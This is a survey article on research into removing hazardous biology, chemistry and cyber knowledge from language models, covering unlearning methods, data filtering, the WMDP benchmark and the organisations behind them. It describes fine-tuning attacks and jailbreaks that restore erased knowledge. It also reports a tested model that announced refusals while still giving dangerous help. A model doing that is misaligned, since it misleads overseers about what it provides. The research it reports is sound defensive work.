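# Organizations and collaborations behind research on removing hazardous knowledge from AI models

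## What removing hazardous knowledge involves and who does which part

Large language models learn from text collected across the internet, some of which covers pathogens, toxic chemicals and ways of breaking into computers. Some AI safety researchers try to produce models without hazardous knowledge, meaning information that could materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They either erase this knowledge from a trained model or keep it out of the training data. The work draws on biosecurity specialists, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and owners of large computers, who seldom belong to the same organization, so many of the main studies are collaborations.

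### A model that refuses and a model that does not know

Developers usually protect against misuse by training a finished model to decline dangerous requests. The hazardous knowledge stays in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so anyone who gets past the refusals can still obtain it.

Harry Potter trivia provides a harmless example. A model trained to refuse questions about Harry Potter will say it cannot discuss the subject when asked to name his two best friends, even though the correct names are still by far its most likely next words.

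In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained Llama-2-7B, a model that Meta had released for download, to forget the Harry Potter books. Before the training, the model put almost all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione" when completing a sentence about Harry's best friends. Afterwards, it completed the sentence with "a talking cat and a dragon".

The last of the three models would have trained from scratch on a corpus without the books or anything written about them. It would never have learned the names in the books, so it could only guess at them. Eldan and Russinovich, who work at Microsoft, did not build this model because training Llama-2-7B took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip that does this work), while the unlearning took about one. Rathi and Radford (2026) did train filtered models, but in medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level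 data filtering*, they removed medical text from the training data and then asked the resulting models everyday health questions. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another gave dry lips as a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

None of the three models gives an ordinary user the right answer, but they differ when someone attacks them. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get past refusal training, can get the names out of the refusing model. It should get nothing out of the other two. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) make this case for unlearning in *The WMDP Benchmark*. EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab that trains open models, makes it for filtering in its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, arguing that a model that does not know how to build a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses.

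### How unlearning and filtering work

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. It starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds the texts whose content the model should lose, and the retain set holds those whose content it should keep. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method that Li and colleagues released, adjusts the model to make one combined score as small as possible:

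$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget term shrinks as the model's internal activity on the forget set moves towards a fixed random direction, which scrambles later processing. The retain term grows as activity on the retain set drifts from its original state. The weight α sets how much the retain term counts.

A good forget term is harder to write than it looks. The obvious idea is to penalize every correct prediction on the forget set. Eldan and Russinovich point out what that does at a line such as "Hello. My name is Harry": the model unlearns how people introduce themselves. What they wanted was the word that a model ignorant of the books would have predicted. To estimate it, they trained a second copy of the model further on the books and marked down every word whose score went up:

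$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - k \cdot \text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each v is a list of scores for all possible next words, k is a positive constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers the scores only of words that the extra training boosted. They also had GPT-4 pick out about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and supply generic substitutes ("Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts). After 120 steps of training on the resulting targets, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had dropped from 22% to zero.

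Hazardous knowledge is harder to isolate by its vocabulary. Virology shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary medicine, and Eldan and Russinovich themselves expected trouble with non-fiction and textbooks. Removing hazardous knowledge also damages other knowledge. *PreUnlearn* (2026) measured the most damage on the forget set, less on other material from the same field, and some even in distant fields.

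Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous text before the model is trained. A classifier, usually a small model trained to sort text, scores each document in the corpus for hazardous content. The developer discards every document that scores above a chosen threshold and trains a new model on the rest. A stricter threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text. Rathi and Radford reduced this loss by filtering out single tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents, which removed as much medical knowledge while preserving more knowledge of biology.

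Filtering training data doesn't help someone who already has a finished model. *ConceptGuard* (2026) gives two more reasons why people still use unlearning: developers have limited control over what a model learns from web-scale data and other people's fine-tuning, and filtering out a dual-use concept removes its good applications along with the harmful ones. The spillover in *PreUnlearn* weakens the second reason, since it suggests that unlearning has much the same fault.

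A hybrid approach, knowledge localization, trains a model so that chosen knowledge sits in a separable set of parameters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a study by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, gave a model detachable modules for fields such as virology. An operator could then switch virology off for the public and leave it on for vetted virologists, without training two models.

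### Tampering

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Businesses use it to adapt models to their own documents, but an attacker can use it to remove refusals or to reteach knowledge that the developer took out. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for this, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, can't monitor the copies or recall them.

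Researchers are therefore interested in tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard by modifying the model itself. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured it at the Swiss university EPFL. They trained one model on unfiltered data and recorded how well it predicted unseen medical papers. Then they took models trained with medical text filtered out, fine-tuned them on medical papers, and counted the tokens each needed to match the first model. At about one billion parameters, a filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens, and a filtered model with RMU also applied caught up after 0.15 million. Their own method, which pushes the model away from medical text at intervals throughout training, raised the figure to 2.09 million. That is about twenty times the figure for filtering alone, but it is only about as much text as twenty novels, so an attacker with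 the right papers would not be delayed for long.

EleutherAI uses the term "tamper resistance" rather than "robustness" because it does not expect filtering to survive fine-tuning on unlimited good data. It hopes filtering will delay tampering enough to protect against people who have little such data.

### Five jobs

The research divides into five jobs, and what each one needs largely settles who can do it.

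Defining and measuring the hazard requires people who understand how someone might make a weapon. It also requires legal advice, because a public test of real weapons knowledge would be dangerous in itself and could breach export law. Public research therefore uses proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous information that is a precursor to, a component of, or closely related to hazardous knowledge. WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Li and colleagues built this way, cost over 200,000 dollars and went through an export-control review with outside counsel. This work needs little computing. University biologists and biosecurity nonprofits such as SecureBio can do it, but a machine-learning group would struggle to do it alone.

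Building removal methods requires machine-learning skill, an open-weight model to practise on and a benchmark made by others. Eldan and Russinovich needed roughly half an hour on four GPUs. *RepSelect* (2026), which presents a newer unlearning method, used WMDP and two other public benchmarks and collected no harmful text, which avoided most of the biological and legal work. Building methods takes the fewest resources to start, and university groups and people on research fellowships do much of it.

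Testing whether removal lasts uses similar skills for the opposite purpose, and there is good reason to have outsiders do it. Li and colleagues attacked RMU with an automated jailbreak and got only gibberish after 2,500 steps, though they acknowledged that the method might hide knowledge more than erase it. Roland and colleagues note that other researchers later fine-tuned unlearned models instead and restored capabilities with only a few examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran their fine-tuning attacks in about 17 hours on two GPUs, but only because WMDP came with a ready collection of relevant papers. They suspect that a lack of good data will hold attackers back more than a lack of computing power.

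Testing teams therefore tend to include both machine-learning and biosecurity specialists. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, worked with Princeton, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, to check whether harmful knowledge survives in filtered models of DNA and proteins. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, is also well suited to testing because it has no model to sell. Casper, who led the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, worked there.

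When researchers train filtered models from scratch, their budget limits both the size of the models and the kind of knowledge they can study. Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. Glarou and Jaggi followed their example, training models of up to about one billion parameters on five GPUs. EleutherAI and UK AISI could afford to train at 6.9 billion parameters and test for biothreat proxy knowledge. The studies with smaller budgets show how filtering removes medical knowledge from small models, and readers have to assume that it would remove weapons knowledge from large ones in the same way.

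AI companies have the computing power to pretrain models, but EleutherAI argues that competition and the risk of copyright suits discourage them from describing how they do it. Anthropic is a partial exception. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built the classifiers, filtered the data and trained the models in-house, but they took their hazard questions from WMDP and give the size of their main model only as "medium".

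Funders of this work don't need to know anything about viruses. Some support is cash, such as the grant that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave for *RepSelect*. Much of it is in kind, meaning computing time, staff or data. The cloud company CoreWeave donated GPUs to EleutherAI. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) used Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the British government funds and the University of Bristol operates.

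The table gives one or two examples for each job. Each organization listed has done or supported that work at least once, but does not necessarily specialize in it.

| Job | Nonprofits and fellowships | Universities | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining and measuring the hazard | SecureBio; Center for AI Safety | MIT; UC Berkeley | Scale AI | UK AISI (grading viral proteins for exclusion) |
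| Building removal methods | Center for AI Safety | EPFL | Microsoft; AE Studio | UK AISI (with EleutherAI) |
| Testing whether removal lasts | SecureBio | Princeton; University of Maryland | Scale AI | UK AISI |
| Training filtered models from scratch | EleutherAI | EPFL; Oxford | Anthropic | UK AISI (protein models) |
| Paying | Coefficient Giving; the ERA fellowship in Cambridge | University of Bristol (operates Isambard-AI) | CoreWeave; Anthropic (its own research) | UK government; Poland's public computing network |

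By 2022 researchers were applying unlearning to language models, mainly for privacy. Eldan and Russinovich published the Harry Potter experiment in October 2023. Li and colleagues released WMDP and RMU in 2024, and fine-tuning attacks on unlearning followed the same year. Two filtering studies appeared in August 2025: the University of Oxford (2025) announced its work with EleutherAI and UK AISI on the 12th, and Anthropic posted Chen and colleagues' study on the 19th. Rathi and Radford published their work on token-level filtering at the start of 2026, and Roland and colleagues published theirs on detachable modules in July. Maiwald and colleagues extended filtering experiments to protein models in October, and Glarou and Jaggi published *DETER* in November.

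## The consortium that built the WMDP benchmark

In March 2024, WMDP gave researchers their first public way to check whether they had removed hazardous knowledge from a language model, using a shared multiple-choice test. Before then, AI companies and governments ran their own tests in private, and each test usually covered only a few routes to a weapon. The main organizations behind WMDP were the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and SecureBio. All three have since formed closer ties with companies whose models are evaluated with such tests.

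### The three organizations

Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, after completing a doctorate at Berkeley. In May 2023, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, the center published a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and more than 500 academics and industry leaders signed it. The center publishes free research, benchmarks and a newsletter, and gives safety researchers free time on a computing cluster. Over 90% of its income in 2023 came through one philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, according to VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk's xAI*. Hendrycks also had experience making this kind of test, having led the work on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

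Scale AI labels the data other companies use to train their models, and it also tests models for customers. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, gave its value as $14 billion. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32*, which introduced WMDP to its readers, also reported that Scale AI would set up a framework for testing AI inside the Pentagon. A well-regarded public benchmark is useful advertising for such a company.

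SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on preventing and detecting engineered pandemics. Its founder, Kevin Esvelt of MIT, invented the CRISPR gene drive, a technique for spreading an engineered gene through a wild population. By January 2024, SecureBio had a small team that built tests of what AI models know about biology, with a slightly different version for each company. According to *Call notes with SecureBio*, from a conversation that month with SoGive, which advises charitable donors, the AI work cost $700,000 for six months, and SecureBio could pay for it from its core funds only until March or April.

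### Who did what

The WMDP paper has 57 authors with 23 affiliations, and a footnote ranks some of them. The two first authors are Nathaniel Li of the Center for AI Safety and Alexander Pan of Berkeley. The second authors are Anjali Gopal of MIT and SecureBio, and Summer Yue and Daniel Berrios of Scale AI. All five third authors list the Center for AI Safety as an affiliation. Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, are listed last as the senior advisers.

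This order suggests that the Center for AI Safety and Berkeley led the research, with SecureBio and Scale AI as the main partners. Li and colleagues include no statement of contributions, so readers can't tell who wrote the biology questions, who ran the unlearning experiments or which organization paid for the questions. At least nine authors list Scale AI as an affiliation, but their tasks are also unclear. The other affiliations include Stanford, Arizona State, the defence contractor RTX BBN Technologies and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

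In the launch post, Li and colleagues credit the Center for AI Safety with convening the consortium "in collaboration with ScaleAI". Five weeks before the launch, SecureBio told SoGive that it was working with the Center for AI Safety to keep AI models from gaining dangerous abilities in pathogen engineering. The Center was leading on computing and deployment, while SecureBio, which had one software engineer, mostly contributed its understanding of biological risk. The notes from that exchange do not mention WMDP, but the description fits the unlearning half of the project well. If this was the same work, biologists identified the dangerous knowledge and machine-learning researchers developed ways to remove it.

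### From threat models to questions

For each field, the experts first wrote a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how an attacker might proceed and where a language model could help. They then wrote questions that an attacker might run into along the way.

| Field | Steps in the threat model | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Choosing a threat, designing it, building it, testing it, learning from the results, release | 1,273 |
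| Cybersecurity | Reconnaissance, finding a weakness and writing an attack, carrying it out, keeping control afterwards | 1,987 |
| Chemistry | Buying materials, synthesis, purification, transport, deployment | 408 |

The experts covered some steps more than others. In cybersecurity, 1,242 of the 1,987 questions concern finding a weakness and writing an attack that uses it. Li and colleagues explain that this is often the hardest stage and can take years against a valuable target, but that once someone has packaged an attack into a tool, much less skilled people can use it. In biology, questions about historical weapons programmes touch on release, but the experts added nothing about the most sensitive step, releasing pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

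The experts found proxies for dangerous knowledge in three ways. Some questions cover precursors to dangerous work. Research on making existing pathogens more transmissible comes before the design of new viruses, so a model that has lost knowledge of the first should have lost much of its knowledge of the second. Other questions fall near the boundary between safe and dangerous knowledge. In chemistry, a topic such as synthesis ranges from harmless to very dangerous, and the experts chose questions just on the safe side. The rest cover components of a threat. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and the experts asked about parts whose main use is offensive.

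WMDP is a multiple-choice exam in specialist detail. One biology question asks which mutation poliovirus often picks up when laboratories grow it in cell culture, and offers four options. The format lets a computer grade any model in minutes. A model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that does well may still be unable to put the facts together into a working plan.

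### Keeping dangerous material out

At least two experts from different organizations checked the quality of every question. The team also asked specialists to flag any question they judged sensitive, and immediately removed each one they flagged. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional specialists reviewed every question in those fields for sensitive information. Outside lawyers helped assess the whole benchmark against two sets of American export rules, one for weapons and one for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

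The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. That test later provided the main evidence that the public questions are a good proxy.

WMDP launched with 4,157 questions, and a revision soon reduced that to 3,668. The benchmark cost over $200,000 to build, or about $55 per remaining question. That is cheap for a question several specialists had to read, but the total is more than most university machine-learning groups could spend on a test.

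Unlearning also needs a forget set. For biology, the team collected the scientific papers the experts drew their questions from. The papers were already public, but a ready-made collection would save an attacker time, so the Center for AI Safety gives it only to people who register. For cybersecurity, the team searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "firewall bypass". It then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive detail and kept those scoring 9 or more.

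These precautions do not eliminate the risk. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark might guide malicious use and make a catastrophe easier to cause.

### What RMU achieved

For each token of text, the forget and retain terms of RMU, the unlearning method in the same paper, are:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \lVert h_{\text{new}} - c\,u \rVert^2 \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

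Here h is the model's internal activity at one chosen layer, before (old) or after (new) the change; u is a fixed random direction; and c sets the target strength of the new activity. Training on the forget term makes text about hazardous topics produce abnormally strong activity, which the later layers can't process. The method changes only three layers, so it takes little compute.

The first version of the method, called CUT, steered the model's activity on hazardous topics towards that of a novice, and the team thought this was why it worked. Further tests showed that the strength of the activity impaired the model and that the direction hardly mattered. The team therefore replaced the novice direction with a random one, which worked at least as well, and renamed the method.

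Li and colleagues tried RMU on three open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

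Earlier unlearning methods did much worse. The team tested three on Zephyr-7B, and the best, SCRUB, lowered the biology score only to 43.8% and lowered the general knowledge score by seven points. The team did not apply RMU to chemistry, because it doubted that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model.

General knowledge dropped only slightly, but neighbouring subjects lost more. On MMLU's introductory virology questions, Zephyr-7B fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is no better than guessing. On computer security it fell from 65% to 45%, while on college biology it lost only about five points. The choice of retain set explains much of this. The team had collected harmless biology papers for it, but RMU worked better when the retain set looked nothing like the forget set. They used Wikipedia articles instead, so nothing in the training was aimed at preserving ordinary virology.

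This also affects the interpretation of the test on the 122 withheld questions. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that removing proxy knowledge also removes the more dangerous knowledge. That is reasonable, but a method that also wipes out introductory virology would probably lower scores on any virology questions, however well the public ones had been chosen. A more precise method would test the proxy better, but the paper doesn't include one.

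The team also looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier to pick the right answer from the unlearned model's internal activity. The classifier did only slightly better than chance. In their jailbreak experiment, the unlearned model produced gibberish, but they used two prompts, so the result is weak evidence about what a persistent attacker could do.

When the team fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. They reported this and said the attack was outside their threat model, which covered companies that keep their models on their own servers. Such a company can let customers fine-tune a model and then apply RMU again before anyone uses it. The developer of an open-weight model can't reapply RMU after other people fine-tune their copies, and the Center for AI Safety told its newsletter readers that the method does not reduce the risks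 from open models.

### The longest answer

WMDP's best-documented flaw is that always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the biology questions right. Question writers often word the correct answer more carefully, which makes it longer, and the expert reviewers were checking for errors and dangerous content, not for patterns like this.

Always choosing the longest answer beats random guessing by 21 points, more than half of Zephyr-7B's 39-point margin before unlearning. A WMDP score therefore mixes knowledge of biology with skill at taking tests, though this doesn't prove that the model used the longest-answer rule.

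How much this matters depends on the removal method. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31%, well below what it would have scored by always picking the longest answer. That suggests the model no longer processed biology questions normally, rather than just not knowing the answers. A model trained on filtered data can still read the questions normally, so it could know nothing about dangerous viruses and still appear to know a good deal by picking the longest answers.

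To test the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two repaired versions of the 1,273 biology questions. One keeps the 868 questions that models could not easily answer through shortcuts. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the four options together, so the model can't compare their lengths. Neither version makes the questions harder.

In the 2024 paper, GPT-4 got 82% of the biology questions right, which left little room to tell stronger models apart. Li and colleagues wrote that many questions came from open-access papers that models had probably memorized, and that the test can't keep up with new threats. They warned that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety.

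### SecureBio's later tests

SecureBio later built harder exams. Its 2025 Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, some with images, about what to do when laboratory experiments go wrong. Expert virologists average about 22% even on questions in their own specialities. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) records that the best language models scored 35.4% in January 2025. GPT-5.5 reached 52% in April 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached about 61% that autumn.

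Other tests cover general laboratory methods, high-risk human pathogens, and facts that only a few specialists know. SecureBio also sets practical tasks for AI agents, such as designing proteins with biological software. It designed another test, BioTIER, partly to help developers decide what to leave out of training data. BioTIER has 542 prompts, which experts sorted into those a model should answer and those it should refuse.

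After helping to write the WMDP benchmark for unlearning, SecureBio also began helping AI companies filter their pretraining data. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who lead SecureBio and its AI team, report in *SecureBio AI* that in 2025 it supplied companies with training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics for this filtering. Developers used this material for several frontier models.

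Most of the newer tests are private. SecureBio licenses some of them to AI companies without sharing the answers, and keeps extra questions in reserve to check whether a model has already seen the others. There are good reasons to keep the tests private, since developers could train on a public test and the tasks are now much closer to real misuse than WMDP's questions were. But WMDP's makers had argued that private tests hinder research, and university groups that want to test a new removal method still rely largely on WMDP's public questions from 2024.

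OpenAI regularly uses SecureBio's services, and gave it unusually deep access to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra to assess them before release. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI provided several versions, including one without any biological safeguards. This access helped SecureBio find a fault, which it describes in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which sent back a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had always blocked these requests, but the fault would have mattered if someone had got past the filters.

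### Ties to AI companies

Scale AI has the largest commercial ties. AI developers were its customers from the start, and a biography in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) mentions work at Scale AI with teams from OpenAI and Meta. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about 14 billion dollars and hired Wang, one of WMDP's two senior advisers, to lead its own AI work. He thus joined a developer whose models can be tested with the benchmark. WMDP had been public for over a year by then, so the deal could not have shaped its questions. The deal matters more for tests that Scale AI has made since. In November 2025, for example, Scale AI, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety worked together again on *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), which tested models of DNA and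 proteins.

Hendrycks has advised xAI since 2023, before WMDP existed, and became an adviser to Scale AI in November 2024. xAI pays him one dollar a year and Scale AI pays him twelve, and he holds no shares in either. Hendrycks gave these figures when Goldman reported the Scale AI appointment, and said that he and the company had already been working together on research for a year. In 2024 he also helped draft a California bill on AI safety while owning a stake in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing AI models. Critics said the bill would create customers for Gray Swan. Hendrycks answered that he would sell the stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

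Working for a dollar removes the obvious financial motive but leaves others, such as wanting to keep influence with a company. Hiring also links the center to AI companies. Its new president, Devin Kim, came from xAI in June 2026 and previously worked at Scale AI.

xAI also uses the benchmark. In its draft safety framework of February 2025, it listed WMDP's biology questions among the tests that might decide whether a model was safe to release, and gave 65% as an example of a limit. That is about what Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, scored before unlearning. It would be a demanding limit for a frontier model if xAI had adopted it, but the draft left the real figure for later. A subsequent version set a different kind of standard, which the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes: the model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. This measures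 whether a model refuses, whereas WMDP was built to measure whether it knows. WMDP still appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December of that year, but only as an example of a benchmark that xAI aligns with expert opinion on biosecurity.

None of this shows that Hendrycks helped xAI get a lenient standard. WMDP became less important to xAI when the company switched from measuring knowledge to measuring refusals, and one would expect an adviser promoting his own test to want the opposite.

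SecureBio's position is more delicate because it publishes judgements on particular products. It asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no money for others. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, has also given it $17.2 million to detect new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio's *Building a three-day early warning* states that the grant pays only for detection and that the team assessing AI models has its own leaders and budget. The grant also places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish.

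SecureBio's general rules forbid payment that depends on its findings and require it to choose its own methods and disclose who paid. AI companies see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results. The record so far supports this. While the grant was under discussion in April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and reported that it sometimes announced a refusal and then gave much of the dangerous help anyway. SecureBio later published that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%.

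These rules deal well with open pressure, but less well with an evaluator that becomes slightly more lenient, without being asked, because it hopes for another contract. SecureBio may also end up assessing a model whose training data it helped choose through its filtering work. Its rules require it to disclose such conflicts, but Mueller and Donoughe do not name the models that used its lists, so outsiders can't check.

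The commercial ties are less of a concern for WMDP because its questions are public. O'Brien and colleagues could find and repair the longest-answer flaw without asking permission. Outsiders can't do the same for a private test, so believing its results requires much more trust in the organization that runs it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. Evaluators would then no longer depend on the particular company they were judging, although their income would still come from the industry.

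## University groups and fellowship programmes that build and test unlearning

In March 2024, Li and colleagues released the WMDP questions and forget sets, the code for RMU, and a copy of Zephyr-7B already treated with it. This gave newcomers to unlearning most of what they would otherwise have had to make themselves. University teams and people on short research fellowships began using the material within months. Some built new removal methods, some tried to break the existing ones, and some asked whether unlearning could ever do what its supporters wanted. Several did more than one of these.

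### What the benchmark saves a small group

WMDP covers material already in models' pretraining data, so a group can download an ordinary model and start unlearning straight away, as *ICCU* (2026) explains. With TOFU, another common benchmark, researchers must first train the model on its fictitious facts.

A group can also reuse published results instead of rerunning other groups' methods. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) presents a method that redirects a model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the parameters unchanged. The team tested it on Zephyr-7B because Li and colleagues had already published results for other methods on that model, which the team could copy into its own table. The method cut the cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, and lowered the general knowledge score by less than one point.

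This convenience has kept the field attached to an old model: researchers were still reporting new results on Zephyr-7B in November 2026.

### Four new methods

Three of the groups described here tried to make unlearning survive fine-tuning, which RMU's designers had not attempted. The group at Northeastern University wanted to erase a subject thoroughly while keeping the model's writing fluent.

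Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, published their method, RepNoise, two months after WMDP. The team came from Dalhousie University and the Vector Institute in Canada, the CISPA security research centre in Germany, the University of Warwick and several other places. They suspected that safety training leaves harmful knowledge intact inside a model and merely steers around it. RepNoise therefore tries to scramble the model's internal activity on harmful text at every layer, by minimizing

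$$L = L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{noise}} - \beta \, L_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first term keeps the model good at predicting harmless text. The noise term shrinks as the model's activity on harmful text becomes more like random noise, and the minus sign rewards the model for predicting harmful text badly. The team tested RepNoise on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, using harmful questions on subjects such as violent crime instead of WMDP. A classifier rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. The heaviest fine-tuning attacks raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to above 0.7, while the score with RepNoise never rose above 0.13.

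That result did not hold up in August 2024, when Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tested RepNoise against a different set of fine-tuning attacks in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. After the attacks, about 75% of harmful requests succeeded, roughly the same share as for an ordinary Llama-3 model with refusal training.

Tamirisa and Bharathi, who were at the University of Illinois and the University of California, San Diego, had both been authors of the WMDP paper. Tamirisa did part of the new work as an intern at the Center for AI Safety. The center also supplied computing time, and Hendrycks was one of the two senior advisers. Their method, TAR, rehearses attacks during training. It starts from a model that already has some safeguard, simulates fine-tuning attacks on it, and adjusts the original parameters so that the attacked copies stay ignorant:

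$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and attack(θ) for the same model after a simulated attack. The two λ weights balance resistance against general ability. The choice of the resistance term, L_TR, matters a lot. When the team rewarded a large prediction error after an attack, the model learned to disrupt the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertainty about the next word worked much better, and eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

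The team then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on a Llama-3 model with eight billion parameters. With RMU, the attacks raised the model's average score on the WMDP biology questions from 31% to 65%, not far below the 70.5% of an untreated model. With TAR, the average after the attacks was only 35%. But TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated general knowledge questions from 67% to 55%, a large loss for anyone hoping to release a useful model.

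Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, were more concerned with what a model says once it has forgotten. All four authors worked at Northeastern University, and one of them, Samuel Marks, was also at Anthropic. A model treated with RMU tends to produce nonsense on hazardous topics, which is unhelpful and also gives away that someone has altered it. Their method, ELM, uses the model's own sense of how an expert and a novice would write. It compares how likely each next word is after a prompt that introduces an expert in bioweapons and after one that introduces a novice, and then trains the model towards

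$$P_{\text{erased}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

ELM makes the words a novice would choose more likely and the words an expert would choose less likely, with η setting the strength. Li and colleagues had dropped a similar novice direction from RMU, but they had applied it to the model's internal activity, whereas Gandikota and colleagues applied the idea to the model's output. On Zephyr-7B, ELM cut the biology score from 64.4% to 29.7%, almost the same as RMU, but a separate language model rated ELM's text as far more natural. Gandikota and colleagues also tried ELM on models of up to 70 billion parameters, which few university groups have done. The larger models stayed fluent without an extra training term that the smaller ones needed.

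Ordinary unlearning can leave a model's parameters at a narrow low point in its training error, where a small change from fine-tuning is enough to undo the unlearning. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), Sijia Liu's group at Michigan State University looked for wider low regions, where the knowledge stays removed even after the parameters shift a little. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes this as training against the worst small change an attacker could make.

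### Tests that found the knowledge still there

Groups that built unlearning methods usually tested their own work, and other groups soon checked whether the erased knowledge was really gone. Łucki, Wei and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Princeton (2024) asked in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* whether unlearning differed from refusal training. They took the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and made two more versions, one with NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method, and one with refusal training on the same hazardous topics. All three scored 28% to 30% on the biology questions, compared with 64% for the original model.

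Under light tampering, the RMU model regained its entire original score. The refusal-trained model regained about four fifths of what it had lost, and the NPO model about half. More fine-tuning restored all three. Unlearning's one advantage was that the hazardous knowledge was harder to read from the model's internal activity. Łucki and colleagues nevertheless concluded that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model, and acknowledged that RMU's designers had not promised protection against such an attacker.

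Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a precise meaning to the difference between hiding and removing. Deeb was a MATS fellow at Harvard, and Roger had done the work at Redwood Research before moving to Anthropic. One of their examples is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, a model that had really lost this fact should have ended up with the same parameters, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, an unlearning procedure U has removed the answer Y from parameters θ only if

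$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

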